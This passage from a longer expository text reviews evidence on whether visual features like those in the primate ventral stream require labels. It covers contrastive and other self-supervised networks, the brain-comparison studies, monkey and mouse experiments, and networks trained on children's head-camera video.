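Besides the mover detector, the system started with the ability to track moving things, a procedure for linking hands to faces through other body parts, and an existing face detector. Face detectors normally learn from labelled faces, so the system relied indirectly on labels. Ullman and colleagues justify the face detector by citing evidence that infants detect faces early, and they leave open whether sensitivity to mover events is innate or learned from something simpler. The videos were also easier than an infant's view, because the camera was stationary and, in many of them, an actor faced it and moved one hand at a time.

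The comparison shows how much a small bias can change what a simple learner finds in about an hour of video. It does not show that a modern self-supervised network would need a special cue to discover hands, because the general-purpose methods that failed date from 2002 to 2010. Of the four kinds of innateness, the mover detector comes closest to a bias of attention with a little content. It selects the moments that matter, and the system learns what hands look like from the videos.

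The cue would not teach an infant to tell a cup from a jug, since a hand moves both. Researchers could test for the cue in young monkeys by repeatedly showing them a mechanical device that picks things up and moves them. If the monkeys learn from the cue, the brain regions that respond to hands should come to respond to the device too.

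## Learning without labels in networks and in the visual cortex

An infant would need special cues like the mover detector less if a general method could learn good visual features from unlabelled experience. In 2014 the evidence suggested that no such method came close to matching IT cortex, and that they fell short because they lacked labels.

### The result that favoured labels

Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte (2014), in *Deep Supervised, but Not Unsupervised, Models May Explain IT Cortical Representation*, compared 37 sets of model features with human IT, measured by fMRI, and with neurons in monkey IT. The test used 96 colour pictures of isolated objects, 92 of which the monkeys had also seen. The score measures how often the same pair of pictures, out of two pairs, is more dissimilar in both the model and the brain. It is 1 if the two always match and 0 if they match half the time,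 so a score of 0.24 means they match in 62% of cases. Because the human data were noisy, even a perfect model would probably have scored between 0.26 and 0.48.

Nine of the 37 sets came from unsupervised learning, and five of those were stages or combinations of stages of one model, HMAX. HMAX alternates layers modelled on simple and complex cells, much as the Neocognitron did, and learns by storing small pieces of photographs as templates. VisNet, another of the nine, strengthens connections so that a unit keeps responding to an object across successive views. Both were small by later standards. The supervised network was AlexNet, trained on 1.2 million labelled photographs.

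| Model | Labels used in training | Human IT | Monkey IT |
|---|---|---|---|
| VisNet | none | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| HMAX, all stages | none | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Supervised HMAX | 884 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| 27 simpler models combined | few or none | 0.17 | 0.25 |
| AlexNet, seventh layer | 1.2 million | 0.24 | 0.29 |

AlexNet beat the combination of simpler models significantly for human IT but not for monkey IT. The simpler models mainly lacked IT's grouping by category. Divisions such as animate versus inanimate explained 40% of the variance in human IT's dissimilarities, but less than 16% in any of the simpler models. IT also grouped human faces with the faces of other animals, while the simpler models grouped only the human faces, which looked alike because most faced the camera.

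Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte concluded that a model of IT needs features trained with labels. But AlexNet differed from the unsupervised models in depth and number of training pictures as well as in labels. The few labels given to the supervised version of HMAX did not help it, and some untrained, hand-designed features scored almost as well as the best unsupervised model. The experiment showed that the unsupervised methods of the time were weak. Testing whether labels mattered required training a deep network on the same photographs without them, which no method then did well.

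### How contrastive learning works

Contrastive learning changed this. It starts by making two altered copies, or views, of each photograph, each typically made by cropping a random part of the picture, enlarging it to full size and shifting its colours. The network turns each view into an embedding, a list of perhaps 128 numbers, scaled so that every embedding lies on the surface of a sphere. Training then adjusts the weights to bring the embeddings of two views of the same photograph together and to move those of different photographs apart.

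Let a and a′ be the embeddings of two views of one photograph, and let k stand for the embeddings of views of other photographs. A common form of the loss is

L = −log { exp(s(a, a′)/τ) / [exp(s(a, a′)/τ) + Σₖ exp(s(a, k)/τ)] }

where s is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, which is 1 when they point the same way and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The constant τ sets how sharply the loss distinguishes between close and distant embeddings. The chick simulations used a version of this formula in which the next two images from the camera took the place of the altered copy.

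This invented example uses three photographs, of a dog, a car and a cup, with τ = 0.5. One view of the dog shows its head and the other shows its hindquarters. The table gives the similarity between the view of the dog's head and each of the other views, early and late in training.

| Compared with the dog's head | Early s | exp(s/0.5) | Late s | exp(s/0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the dog's hindquarters | 0.2 | 1.49 | 0.9 | 6.05 |
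| the car | 0.3 | 1.82 | −0.2 | 0.67 |
| the cup | 0.1 | 1.22 | 0.0 | 1.00 |

Early in training, the fraction inside the logarithm is 1.49/4.54, or 0.33, the same as guessing at random among three pictures, and the loss is 1.11. Late in training, the fraction is 6.05/7.72, or 0.78, and the loss is 0.24. The size of each adjustment depends on how wrong the network is. Early on, the car makes up 40% of the total and the cup 27%, so training pushes the car away from the dog harder than it pushes the cup.

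Contrastive training uses the supervised loss from the start of the comparison, L = −ln p, for a different task. Instead of assigning a picture to one of 1,000 categories, the network has to pick out which of the other pictures came from the same photograph. The computer has the correct answer because it made the copies.

Without the second half of the loss, a network could bring the two views together by giving the same output for every image. Storing other images is one way to prevent this, but *Mouse visual cortex as a limited resource system* lists several methods that avoid the problem without comparing a view with any other image, such as discouraging the numbers in an embedding from duplicating one another.

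The loss has no term that brings images of two different dogs together, and if both are in the same batch it pushes their embeddings apart. Categories appear anyway because the network must match a dog's head with the same dog's hindquarters. It cannot do this pixel by pixel, so it needs features that survive cropping and recolouring, such as the texture of fur or the kinds of shape that occur together on an animal. Another dog has many of the same features, so its embedding ends up nearby.

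### Matching the ventral stream without labels

Zhuang, Yan and colleagues (2019), in *Self-supervised Neural Network Models of Higher Visual Cortex Development*, trained the same 18-layer network with several unlabelled methods and used each version to predict the responses of neurons in macaque V4 and IT. Networks trained on tasks that involve one picture at a time, such as colouring in a grey photograph or estimating the depth of each point, predicted V4 well but not IT. Networks trained with methods that relate many pictures to one another, such as contrastive learning, predicted both. The best of these did slightly better than the same network trained with ImageNet's labels. So when an unlabelled method fails to match IT, as in 2014, the cause may be the task it was trained on rather than the lack of labels.

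In *Unsupervised neural network models of the ventral visual stream*, Zhuang, Yan and colleagues (2021) reported that contrastive networks predicted neural responses in several areas of the ventral stream as well as or better than the best supervised networks. Successive layers of the contrastive networks corresponded to successive areas. The team also obtained brain-like features by training networks on video from head cameras worn by children.

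Konkle and Alvarez (2022), in *A self-supervised domain-general learning framework for human ventral stream representation*, made a similar comparison with human fMRI. They used networks with nearly the same design as AlexNet. They trained some without labels, by making five views of each photograph and moving each view's embedding towards the average of the five and away from the embeddings of the 4,096 most recent images. They trained others on the same photographs with labels.

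The networks trained without labels classified pictures less accurately than a supervised network. When Konkle and Alvarez classified each ImageNet picture by the labels of its 200 nearest neighbours in the network's embedding, they got 37% right, against 59% for a supervised network and 3.5% for an untrained one. Chance is 0.1%, since there are 1,000 categories.

They found no such disadvantage in how well the networks matched the brain. One set of pictures showed eight items, each in five orientations, and the other showed 72 everyday objects. The table gives the percentage of explainable variance in the brain's dissimilarities that each kind of network accounted for.

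| Pictures and training | Early visual areas | Middle of the ventral stream | Later ventral stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight items, no labels | 88 | 84 | 94 |
| Eight items, labels | 82 | 91 | 87 |
| 72 objects, no labels | 74 | 47 | 32 |
| 72 objects, labels | 65 | 41 | 28 |

After correction for the number of tests, the supervised networks were never significantly better than those trained without labels. Untrained networks did about as well as trained ones in early visual areas, but clearly worse in the later ventral stream. These results come from an analysis that first fitted a weighted sum of network units to each point in the brain. Standard similarity analysis, which does not reweight the units, gave lower scores, and the supervised networks did better in one case, for responses to the eight rotated items in the later ventral stream.

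*Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions* found category-selective units in contrastive networks trained on varied, unlabelled images. Disabling units selective for different categories damaged different abilities. The networks' features predicted responses in face-selective regions of human cortex better than those of a network trained only on faces. These results somewhat support the idea that a face region can form through general visual learning, without a separate mechanism for faces, but they don't explain why the region's location is consistent.

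These studies removed the main reason for thinking that IT-like features require labels. A network can learn these features at least as well from unlabelled photographs as from labelled ones.

### What labels still add

Labels made more difference to how closely networks matched primates' choices. Zhuang and colleagues (2019) trained classifiers on each network's features to recognise 24 kinds of object, then compared the classifiers' confusions with those of people and monkeys. The best network trained without labels matched primates less well than the supervised one. Adding labels for 3% of ImageNet, about 36,000 photographs, closed part of the gap.

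An infant hears 36,000 usable labels in one to three months of waking life, at the rates estimated from home recordings and toy play. That number is realistic for a child, although the network's 36,000 photographs all show different things, while a child mostly hears the same few labels repeated. Monkeys hear no names, but in laboratory tests like this one, rewards teach them which answer is correct, much as labels would.

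People judge gloss more like a network trained without labels than like one trained with them. A highlight on a vase depends on the material, the lighting and the shape, so people often misjudge gloss, and an infant has no teacher to supply the correct value. In *Unsupervised learning predicts human perception and misperception of gloss*, Storrs, Anderson and Fleming (2021) rendered 10,000 images of bumpy surfaces, choosing from a set of materials of which half were shiny and half matte. One kind of network learned without labels to summarise each image in ten numbers and to predict its pixels from them. Another learned from labels to sort the images into high and low gloss.

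Both kinds of network allowed new surfaces to be classified almost perfectly, with 99.3% accuracy when trained without labels and 99.4% when trained with them. Twenty people then rated 50 new surfaces that ranged from almost matte to almost mirror-like. The unlabelled networks' estimates accounted for 84% of the variance in these ratings, compared with 40% for the supervised networks. The unlabelled networks also predicted people's judgements better than the true reflectance did, so they shared some human errors.

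As in the comparison of children with networks, shared errors are better evidence than accuracy. But the two kinds of network differed in architecture as well as training. The supervised one was also trained to choose between two answers, which hardly required it to represent degrees of gloss. A supervised network trained on a continuous scale would make a fairer comparison.

### Alterations chosen by engineers

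Contrastive learning removes labels but not all human guidance, because engineers choose how to alter the pictures. A network trained on recoloured copies has to give a red apple and its greenish copy similar embeddings, so it learns to rely less on colour. This may help it recognise cars, but it would hinder a monkey looking for ripe fruit. Training on random crops similarly makes the network more tolerant of changes in position and size. By choosing these alterations, engineers in effect specify which changes leave an object the same, which is much of what the ventral stream has to work out.

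Konkle and Alvarez altered the training images in the same ways for networks trained with and without labels, so this objection does not explain why the two kinds matched the brain equally well. But it does limit what the networks can tell us about infants, because nobody prepares altered copies of what an infant sees.

Konkle and Alvarez reply that an animal can produce its own views. They compare the crops to eye movements, which bring different parts of a scene to the centre of gaze. A step forward makes an object look larger, and a passing cloud changes its colours. The brain also has information about the animal's own movements, which the networks lacked, and could use it to learn how an image should change when the eyes move instead of learning to ignore the change. The brain could also have a counterpart to the stored images, since the ventral stream sends signals to the hippocampus,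 which is needed for remembering recent events.

The chick simulations and the networks that Cai and colleagues trained on video had already replaced most of the alterations with a rule that groups successive images. This rule is also an inductive bias, but it makes a single assumption, which is usually true of the world, instead of relying on a list of permitted changes.

### Photographs chosen by people

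Even without its labels, ImageNet reflects human choices. A photographer has usually put one object near the middle of the frame, at a convenient size, and the dataset's makers chose the picture because it showed that object well. Two crops of a photograph of a dog will probably both contain part of the dog. Two crops of what an infant sees from a high chair might contain a spoon and a curtain, and contrastive learning would treat them as the same thing. The dataset also reflects its makers' choice of categories, which include 90 breeds of dog.

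To test how much this matters, Konkle and Alvarez trained the same kind of network on other collections, which contained different photographs of objects, photographs of places, close-up faces, or a mixture. On average, the match with the brain changed by less than 0.044 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The exception was the network trained only on faces, which matched the middle and later ventral stream markedly less well for the rotated objects. For the 72 everyday objects, however, it matched the later ventral stream as well as the ImageNet network did, although none of its training pictures had been chosen to show an object.

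ImageNet's particular categories are evidently not essential. But all these collections consist of still photographs that people chose to take, so the test does not cover what an infant sees. The measure also may not be very sensitive to what a network has learned about objects, since the score hardly changes when a network learns only from faces.

### Why different networks score alike

*A large-scale examination of inductive biases shaping high-level visual representation* (Conwell, Prince and colleagues, 2024) compared 224 networks with human visual cortex, using more than 1.8 billion regressions. With other factors held constant, convolutional networks scored nearly the same as transformers, and networks trained on images alone scored nearly the same as networks trained to match images with text. The choice of training images had the largest and most consistent effect. This need not contradict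 Konkle and Alvarez, because the largest of several effects can still be small. Many of the networks had similar scores but clearly different internal features, which led Conwell and colleagues to suggest that the standard methods for comparing networks with brains are too flexible.

Networks trained only on text can predict activity in human visual cortex from captions of the pictures a person is looking at, and some researchers have taken this as a sign that language partly organises human vision. *Monkey See, Model Knew* applied the same procedure to four people and six rhesus macaques, using 1,000 captioned photographs, and found much the same pattern of scores in both species. Since macaques have no language, a language model's success cannot show that the visual system it predicts has learned from words. Likewise, the success of a network trained on labels cannot show that the visual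 system has learned from labels.

Chen and Bonner (2025), in *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, offer an explanation for why such different networks score similarly. They examined hundreds of thousands of dimensions, or patterns of variation, in the responses of networks with different designs, tasks and training images. The dimensions that recurred in almost every network were also the most similar to activity in human visual cortex. Reducing a network to fewer than ten of its most universal dimensions had little effect on its similarity to the brain.

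If that is right, the usual scores mainly detect features that almost any reasonable learner will find in natural images. Labelled and unlabelled training would then both produce the same features, and a brain might acquire them in a third way. The scores may also exaggerate the importance of these features. *Representation Biases* points out that networks represent some features much more strongly than others for reasons such as simplicity, which could distort comparisons with brains.

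The measures still separated trained from untrained networks in the later ventral stream and, in IT, contrastive learning from colouring in photographs. They also show that all the networks are missing something. For the 72 everyday objects, networks trained either way accounted for less than a third of the explainable variance in the later ventral stream. Newer contrastive methods that categorise much better did not close this gap. *Limits to visual representational correspondence* (Xu and Vaziri-Pashkam, 2021) used representational similarity analysis on 14 convolutional networks and likewise found that none fully captured the later stages of human vision. The networks also failed to capture responses to artificial objects in either early or later areas, whatever their architecture or training.

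Konkle and Alvarez suspect that the missing part concerns shape. In earlier work with the same brain data, people's judgements of the objects' similarity in shape matched the later ventral stream better than judgements of their similarity in meaning. Convolutional networks rely heavily on texture. If this explains the gap, adding labels would not close it, since the supervised networks had labels and showed the same gap.

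### Size, training and images varied separately

Most comparisons use pretrained networks that differ in several ways at once. Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and DINOv3*, avoided this by training eight versions of DINOv3, a self-supervised transformer, from scratch, with 21 million to 7 billion parameters. DINOv3 learns by matching the output of a slowly changing copy of itself that receives a different view of the same picture. The team compared the versions with fMRI from eight people and with magnetic recordings from four, which show the timing of brain activity more precisely.

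Larger networks were consistently but only slightly better at predicting fMRI responses. After equal training on 1.7 billion images, the average correlation between predicted and measured responses rose from 0.096 in the smallest of four networks to 0.107 in the largest, which had about 50 times as many parameters. The version with 7 billion parameters reached 0.09 in a separate analysis. The benefit may not continue at that size, or the two analyses may have averaged the data differently. These averages cover a large part of the brain, and the correlation at the best-predicted point was 0.45.

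To test the effect of the images, the team trained three networks of the same size on 10 million pictures each. One set showed everyday subjects, another showed the ground from satellites, and the third showed cells under a microscope. All three networks became more similar to the brain with training, but the one trained on everyday pictures became the most similar, even in V1. Some brain-like features can therefore come from pictures unlike anything a primate has seen. The researchers could not tell whether the advantage of everyday pictures comes from simple properties such as colour and texture or from what the pictures show.

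Training made the largest difference. In the 7-billion-parameter network, the average correlation rose from 0.03 to 0.09. It reached half its final value after about 800 million image presentations, roughly the number of fixations a 14-year-old has made by the highest of Huber and colleagues' estimates. The untrained network already had a third of the final value, so only a quarter of the improvement had occurred by then. Removing labels from training does not by itself enable a network to learn from as little visual input as a child does.

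The network came to resemble early visual areas first and regions at the front of the brain last. Raugel and colleagues compare this order with the maturation of the human cortex, because the regions that the network matched late also expand most between infancy and adulthood (a correlation of 0.88). But the timing of the match correlated even more strongly with a region's distance from V1 (0.91). Many properties of the cortex change gradually from back to front, and any of them would produce a similar correlation. All the brain data came from adults, so the comparison cannot show that infants acquire these features in the same order.

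Seven other networks, including some trained with labels, had broadly similar scores after training. Like the earlier results, the 2026 results suggest that labels make little difference to how well a network matches the brain, and that the images and the amount of training matter more.

### Swapping objects during an eye movement

Comparing trained networks with mature brains cannot show how a brain learned, so some researchers have changed what an animal sees and recorded the effect on its neurons. In 2008 Nuo Li and James DiCarlo tested whether the monkey inferior temporal cortex (IT) links images that follow one another. They made use of the moments when the monkey's eyes are moving and it sees little.

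Li and DiCarlo showed a monkey an object away from the centre of its gaze, and the monkey moved its eyes to look at it. Normally, the eyes land on the same object that was just at the edge of vision. At one position on the screen, Li and DiCarlo swapped the object for a different one while the eyes were moving. At another position they left it unchanged, as a control. If a neuron preferred a cup to a boat, for example, a cup at the edge of vision became a boat at the centre when it appeared at the altered position, and a boat became a cup.

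If the brain assumes that images close together in time show the same object, it should learn to treat a cup at the altered position as a boat. As predicted, the neurons' preference for one object over the other weakened at the altered position but not at the control position, and the change was measurable after about an hour. General tiredness or familiarity with the objects would have affected both positions. The monkey received no information about what either object was and no indication that the two belonged together.

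This is direct evidence in a primate for the learning rule that the chick experiments suggested. It also answers part of the objection about alterations chosen by engineers, since the monkey's own eye movements supplied the pairs of views. Jia, Hong and DiCarlo (2021) report in *Unsupervised changes in core object recognition behavior are predicted by neural plasticity* that such changes in IT neurons predict how recognition behaviour changes after unlabelled experience.

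However, the monkeys already had mature visual systems. A rule that can alter an adult's tolerance to position may also have built that tolerance in infancy, but the experiment did not test this. Linking successive views also does not explain how the brain groups different cups, because one cup rarely changes into another. Contrastive networks group cups by the features they share, and swapping experiments do not show whether IT does the same.

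### Mice that only looked

In *Unsupervised pretraining in biological neural networks*, Zhong, Baptista and colleagues (2025) asked how much of the change seen in visual cortex after training depends on learning the task. An animal taught to tell two images apart also spends weeks looking at them, and this exposure could explain some of the improvement in how well its neurons distinguish the images. Neuroscientists often attribute that improvement to the task.

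Mice ran on a floating ball through virtual corridors four metres long, whose walls showed pieces of large photographs of natural textures. One group was trained with water rewards, which were available in a corridor with one texture, such as leaves, but not in a corridor with another, such as circles. After about two weeks, these mice licked in anticipation only in the rewarded corridor. A second group ran through the same corridors for a similar time without rewards. A third saw only striped patterns, to control for the effect of running in virtual reality.

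The team recorded between 20,000 and 90,000 neurons at once in V1 and the areas around it. For each neuron, they calculated the difference between its average responses in the two corridors and divided it by a measure of how much those responses varied. Baek and colleagues used a very similar index for face units. The team counted a neuron as selective if its index was at least 0.3 in either direction.

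After training, many more neurons were selective in a group of areas on the inner side of the visual cortex. The same happened in the mice that had only looked, without rewards, but not in those that had seen stripes. This comparison included four trained mice, nine unrewarded ones and three that saw stripes. In areas towards the front, however, only the trained mice developed neurons that became active in the rewarded corridor and fell silent when the water came, as if they signalled that a reward was expected.

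The team then introduced a second piece of the leaf photograph, without a reward. The trained mice at first licked there too, but learned to stop over about a week. Their neurons' responses to the two pieces became more distinct, and so did those of the unrewarded mice. Contrastive learning has a similar effect because it separates every image from every other, including images of the same kind. But many other unsupervised rules would also make familiar images more distinct, and the experiment did not test which rule the mice used.

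If looking alone prepares the cortex, it should speed up later learning. In a separate experiment, 11 mice ran through the textured corridors without rewards for ten days, seven ran through striped ones, and five had no such experience. All then trained with rewards for five days. The mice that already knew the textures began to distinguish the corridors on the first day they had to lick for water, and the others did not. By the fifth day, all three groups did well. Similarly, a network that first learns from unlabelled images needs fewer labels afterwards, and a child who has watched cups for months before hearing the word might benefit in the same way.

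The comparison with primate object recognition is loose. The mice had to distinguish textures, which does not require recognising an object from a new angle. The areas that changed most have no agreed counterpart in the ventral stream. Researchers more often compare the ventral stream with areas on the outer side of the mouse's visual cortex, but these showed no increase in the number of selective neurons. With so few animals, the task may also have contributed to the change even though the two groups changed similarly.

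The mice were at least two months old when recorded, so this learning took place in a brain that could already see. Even in mice that had never seen the textures, neural responses grouped a new piece of leaf with the first one and apart from the circles, so unlabelled experience in this experiment refined a distinction that the mouse cortex could already make. Two of the mice had grown up in complete darkness, and Zhong and colleagues saw no difference between them and the rest, but two animals are too few to show that early vision is unnecessary.

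## Networks trained on video from children's head cameras

Researchers have trained networks on video from cameras worn on children's heads to find out what a network can learn from the scenes a child happens to see, rather than from photographs people chose to take.

### What the cameras record

Two collections supply most of the footage. SAYCam has nearly 500 hours from three children, called S, A and Y, who wore a camera for an hour or two a week between the ages of about 6 and 32 months. The 2025 release of BabyView, a newer collection, has 868 hours, mostly from 34 children aged between five months and three years.

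The videos capture only a small part of what even one child sees. In *Learning high-level visual representations from a child's perspective without strong inductive biases*, Orhan and Lake (2023) used 194 hours of video from one child, S, recorded over two years. If S was awake for 4,000 hours a year, that is about 2.4% of what S saw in that time. The videos from all three children together provide roughly 40 days of visual experience, and Orhan and Lake estimate that a realistic amount would be about a hundred times as much.

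A head camera also misses much of a child's experience. It points where the head points, so the video does not show which part of the scene the child was looking at. It does not record how a toy feels in the hand, or the signals the brain uses to sense that the head is turning. The picture is coarse and often blurred. A network trained on the video also cannot choose what it sees next. It cannot turn a cup over to look at the bottom, although it benefits from the recording when the child did so.

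Orhan and Lake point out that these gaps could bias the comparison in either direction. A learner that chooses its own actions might learn more than a network does from the same hours of experience. But the networks use a learning algorithm that a brain probably could not run in the same form, so they may learn more from the video than a brain with no innate structure would.

### How much video would be enough

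Orhan (2021), in *How much human-like visual experience do current self-supervised learning algorithms need*, estimated how much video a network would have to watch before it recognised objects as well as a person. The study combined SAYCam with footage from adults' head cameras and 640 hours of feature films, included because people also watch films, for a total of 1,301 hours. One network learned to predict which five-minute stretch of video a frame came from. Another was trained with DINO, a forerunner of the DINOv3 method that Raugel and colleagues compared with brain scans. Orhan trained each kind of network on all the video and on a tenth, a hundredth and a thousandth of it.

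The human standard came from two trained adults. They learned from 13 labelled photographs in each of ImageNet's 1,000 categories and had five guesses at each new picture. One was wrong 5.1% of the time and the other 12.0%, so Orhan set human level at 90% correct. After training on video, the networks had their weights adjusted by few-shot fine-tuning on the same number of labels, 13,000 in all. With all 1,301 hours of video, both kinds of network scored about 43%.

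Accuracy rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the amount of video, so Orhan extended the line until it reached 90%:

accuracy = a + b log₁₀(hours)

When such a line is shallow, small differences in its slope produce large differences in the estimate. For the network that learned to place frames in time, the estimate was 900,000 years, which implies a gain of about seven percentage points each time the video grows tenfold. A gain of eight points would have lowered the estimate to roughly 125,000 years. The line for DINO was shallower and gave an estimate of 1.4 billion years, with a 95% confidence interval from 30 million to 300 billion.

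| Labels used after training on video | Placing frames in time | DINO |
|---|---|---|
| 13,000 (about 1% of ImageNet) | 900,000 years | 1.4 billion years |
| 26,000 (2%) | 6,400 years | 2.3 million years |
| 1.28 million (all), training one added layer | 3.9 years | 1,000 years |

The years in the table are years of continuous video, with no breaks for sleep. Doubling the number of labels cuts the estimate by a factor of 140 for one method and 600 for the other. Orhan tried the larger number of labels because the two adults, unlike the networks, had surely already learned the names of many ImageNet categories. An infant hears 26,000 usable labels in two months or less, though mostly for the same few things.

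The bottom row gives the result of a linear probe, which freezes the network and trains one added layer. This is the only estimate within a human lifetime, but the probe uses as many labels as ordinary supervised training, so the estimate is a poor guide to what a child could do. The result mainly shows that a simple rule fitted to more than a million labels can make up for rather weak visual features.

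To reach human-level accuracy on distorted pictures, one method would need an estimated 30 million years or more of visual experience, and DINO would need over a trillion. Extra labels hardly changed these estimates. The schoolchildren tested by Huber and colleagues coped with similar distortions after a few years of seeing.

Orhan lists several reasons why the estimates might be too low. The films and the many camera wearers supplied more variety than one person's life would, and progress would probably slow as accuracy approached 90%. The human standard tends to make the estimates too high, because the two adults had trained for a test that includes many breeds of dog. A child who could not tell a Norfolk terrier from a Norwich terrier would fail many of its questions but could still recognise objects well.

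### Larger networks and sharper images

Two years later, Orhan reached a very different answer. The 2021 networks were small and processed small images, so some of their inefficiency might not have come from how they learned. They had 25 to 88 million parameters, whereas Orhan roughly estimated that the human brain has 100 trillion connections devoted to vision.

Orhan (2023), in *Scaling may be all you need for achieving human-level object recognition capacity*, varied the amount of video, the size of the network and the resolution of the images together. The networks were masked autoencoders, which see a fifth of the patches in an image and learn to fill in the rest. They came in six versions, with 22 to 633 million parameters and images of up to 476 by 476 pixels. Orhan trained each version on 13 sets of video, ranging from half an hour to 4,971 hours, and fitted one formula to the 78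 results:

accuracy = (αₙ log n + βₙ)(α_d log d + β_d)(αᵣ log r + βᵣ)

where n is the amount of video, d is the number of parameters, r is the number of pixels in an image, and the six α and β values are constants chosen to fit the data. Because the three brackets multiply, a larger network with sharper images gains more from each extra hour of video. With the smallest network and the smallest images, the formula still gives between one million and 100 million years, much as in 2021.

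| Scenario | Hours of video | Parameters | Image size | Accuracy with 1% of labels | Accuracy with 2% of labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest network trained | 5,000 | 0.6 billion | 476 × 476 | 59.8% | 71.4% |
| All three doubled | 10,000 | 1.3 billion | 672 × 672 | 71.8% | 83.1% |
| All three quadrupled | 20,000 | 2.5 billion | 952 × 952 | 83.5% | 93.6% |

The top row contains measurements, and the other two rows are extrapolations. Only one extrapolated figure exceeds 90%, and it assumes 20,000 hours of video. Orhan describes this as 2.3 years of video, which counts 24 hours a day. A young child awake for 4,000 hours a year would need five years to see as much.

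The extrapolation is short, since each quantity grows only fourfold, and two other formulas gave broadly similar results. But this formula has no upper limit. Doubling every quantity once more would take the last column past 100%, so the formula must fail close to the range where Orhan relies on it.

Most of the video also did not come from children. The Ego4D collection, which shows 923 people going about their daily activities, supplied 74% of the hours, and SAYCam supplied 10%. Orhan defends the mixture by citing the work with Lake, in which 200 hours of Ego4D trained a network about as well as 200 hours from one child. That may not hold for 20,000 hours, because the people in Ego4D contributed about four hours each, so new kitchens keep appearing, whereas video from one child's home soon stops showing new things.

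Robustness again required more. Orhan had to multiply everything by 25 and use 2% of the labels to get within two points of the 72.3% that people score on distorted pictures. With only the 321 practice pictures that people had received, the projection was 45%. At that scale, the video would last 14.2 years without a break, or 21 years for someone awake 16 hours a day.

The 2023 result therefore shows that the 2021 figures were an unreliable measure of what evolution supplies, but not that a network can learn to see from a childhood's worth of video. Part of the million-year shortfall came from small networks and coarse images, and another large part depended on how many labels the test allowed.

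### Features learned from one child

However, a child learns from its own surroundings, not from the pooled experience of 900 people. Orhan, Gupta and Lake (2020), in *Self-supervised learning through the eyes of a child*, had already trained networks separately on each SAYCam child's video. A classifier added to these networks could use their learned features to sort objects accurately into categories, including examples it had not been trained on, although the features did not correspond strictly to categories.

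Orhan and Lake repeated this with newer methods and more tests. Their main network was a vision transformer, which started with no information about which patches of an image were neighbours. They tested it on nine tasks, including naming objects and places and marking out the objects in a picture. Nearly all the tasks used a linear probe. They expressed each score as a percentage of what the same design achieved after training on all of ImageNet, also without labels.

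The network trained on 194 hours of video from S averaged 69.7%, and those trained on video from A and Y averaged 66.5% and 64.5%. An untrained network averaged 18.6%. Training on a tenth of ImageNet, about 128,000 varied photographs, gave 69.7%, the same as training on S's video.

The network grouped images partly by category before it was given any labels. When Orhan and Lake averaged its responses to each of ImageNet's 1,000 categories, the averages for different kinds of dog lay near one another, as did those for birds, vehicles and musical instruments. S cannot have seen most of these things. In the trained network, the pictures closest to a photograph of an elephant often showed other mammals, whereas an untrained network mostly grouped pictures by colour.

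The networks were weaker at separating an object from its surroundings. They attended more to the background than networks trained on ImageNet did, and had trouble recognising an object against a new background. Networks trained on small parts of ImageNet had the same fault, which suggests that a learner has to see objects against many backgrounds before it learns to ignore the background. Orhan and Lake also trained a network to complete pictures from the top half. It could continue an object's colour, texture and rough outline but was bad at details such as a dog's legs.

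Orhan and Lake suggest that an innate ability to divide a scene into objects may be unnecessary, since a generic learner can partly learn to do this, though they leave open whether it could learn to do so fully. The networks' weakness with backgrounds is a reason for caution. Four-month-olds can use movement to tell which parts belong to the same object, but these networks learned from single frames, which contain no movement.

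### Attaching words to what the child sees

The added classifiers in these tests learned from clean labels, which a child never gets. In *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child*, Vong, Wang and colleagues (2024) replaced the labels with what people said. They used 61 hours of S's recordings, about 1% of the child's waking hours between 6 and 25 months, with 37,500 transcribed utterances and 600,000 frames.

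The network had one part for images and another for words. The image part had first learned from S's video without labels. Contrastive learning then moved each utterance closer to the frames that accompanied it and away from the others. If someone said "you want to pour that in the bucket?" while a bucket was in view, this slightly strengthened the link between the word "bucket" and the bucket, but equally its links to the sand, the spade and the child's knees. The word could become linked more closely to buckets than to anything else only over many such moments.

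In the test, the network received a word and chose among four images, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. One set of images came from S's video and covered 22 words. The other showed 64 kinds of object on a white background.

| Network | S's own surroundings | New objects on white |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on S's frames and utterances | 61.6% | 34.7% |
| Same, with utterances shuffled among frames | 26.7% | 25.6% |
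| Same, with random visual features | 38.0% | 23.4% |
| CLIP, trained on 400 million captioned web images | 66.7% | 99.4% |
| S's visual features, with one layer trained on labels | 81.6% | 90.7% |

The shuffled version was trained on the same words and frames but learned nothing useful, so the success depends on what people said while an object was visible. The random features show how much the earlier visual learning contributed. That contribution agrees with Clerkin and Smith's suggestion that an infant builds up a visual memory of cups before learning the word. The order was not essential here, though, since a network that learned to see and to link words at the same time still scored 58.3%.

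The last row of the table suggests that the network's 34.7%, well below CLIP's score, was due mainly to a weak link between words and objects rather than to its visual features. The same kind of features, learned from S's video, supported 90.7% accuracy on the new objects when a classifier was trained on labelled pictures of that kind. Some words were very rare, such as "kayak", "pizza" and "desk", which had only three examples each. The network linked others to the wrong thing, such as "hand" to sand, because people mostly said "hand" when S was playing with sand.

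Vong and colleagues also compared ordinary speech with direct labels. A classifier trained on 1% of the hand-labelled frames did slightly better than the network that learned from speech. The researchers estimate from the numbers of training examples that one label is worth at least seven natural utterances. The counts of usable labels in a year of childhood already exclude most unhelpful speech, so dividing them by seven would discount that speech twice.

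The network learned from written transcripts, so it did not have to find words in a stream of sound, and it went through the recordings many times. Within those limits, the study shows that a few dozen early words can be learned by association, without built-in rules about what words are likely to mean. The study provides less evidence about vision, because the network started with visual features learned in separate training.

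### Predicting a frame from the one before

All these networks need some labels or words before anyone can find out what they have learned. Aw and colleagues designed the Zero-shot World Model (ZWM) to avoid this. "Zero-shot" means the network performs a task without having received any examples of it. The version trained on BabyView is called BabyZWM.

Training uses pairs of frames between 150 and 450 milliseconds apart. Each frame is divided into 1,024 small patches. The network receives all of the first frame and a random 10% of the patches from the second, and has to predict the rest of the second:

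loss = average of ‖f₂ − Ψ(f₁, 10% of f₂)‖²

where f₁ and f₂ are the two frames and Ψ is the network's prediction. The loss is simply the squared difference between the predicted and the real pixels. There are no labels and no recoloured copies, so this method avoids most of the alterations that engineers choose for contrastive learning.

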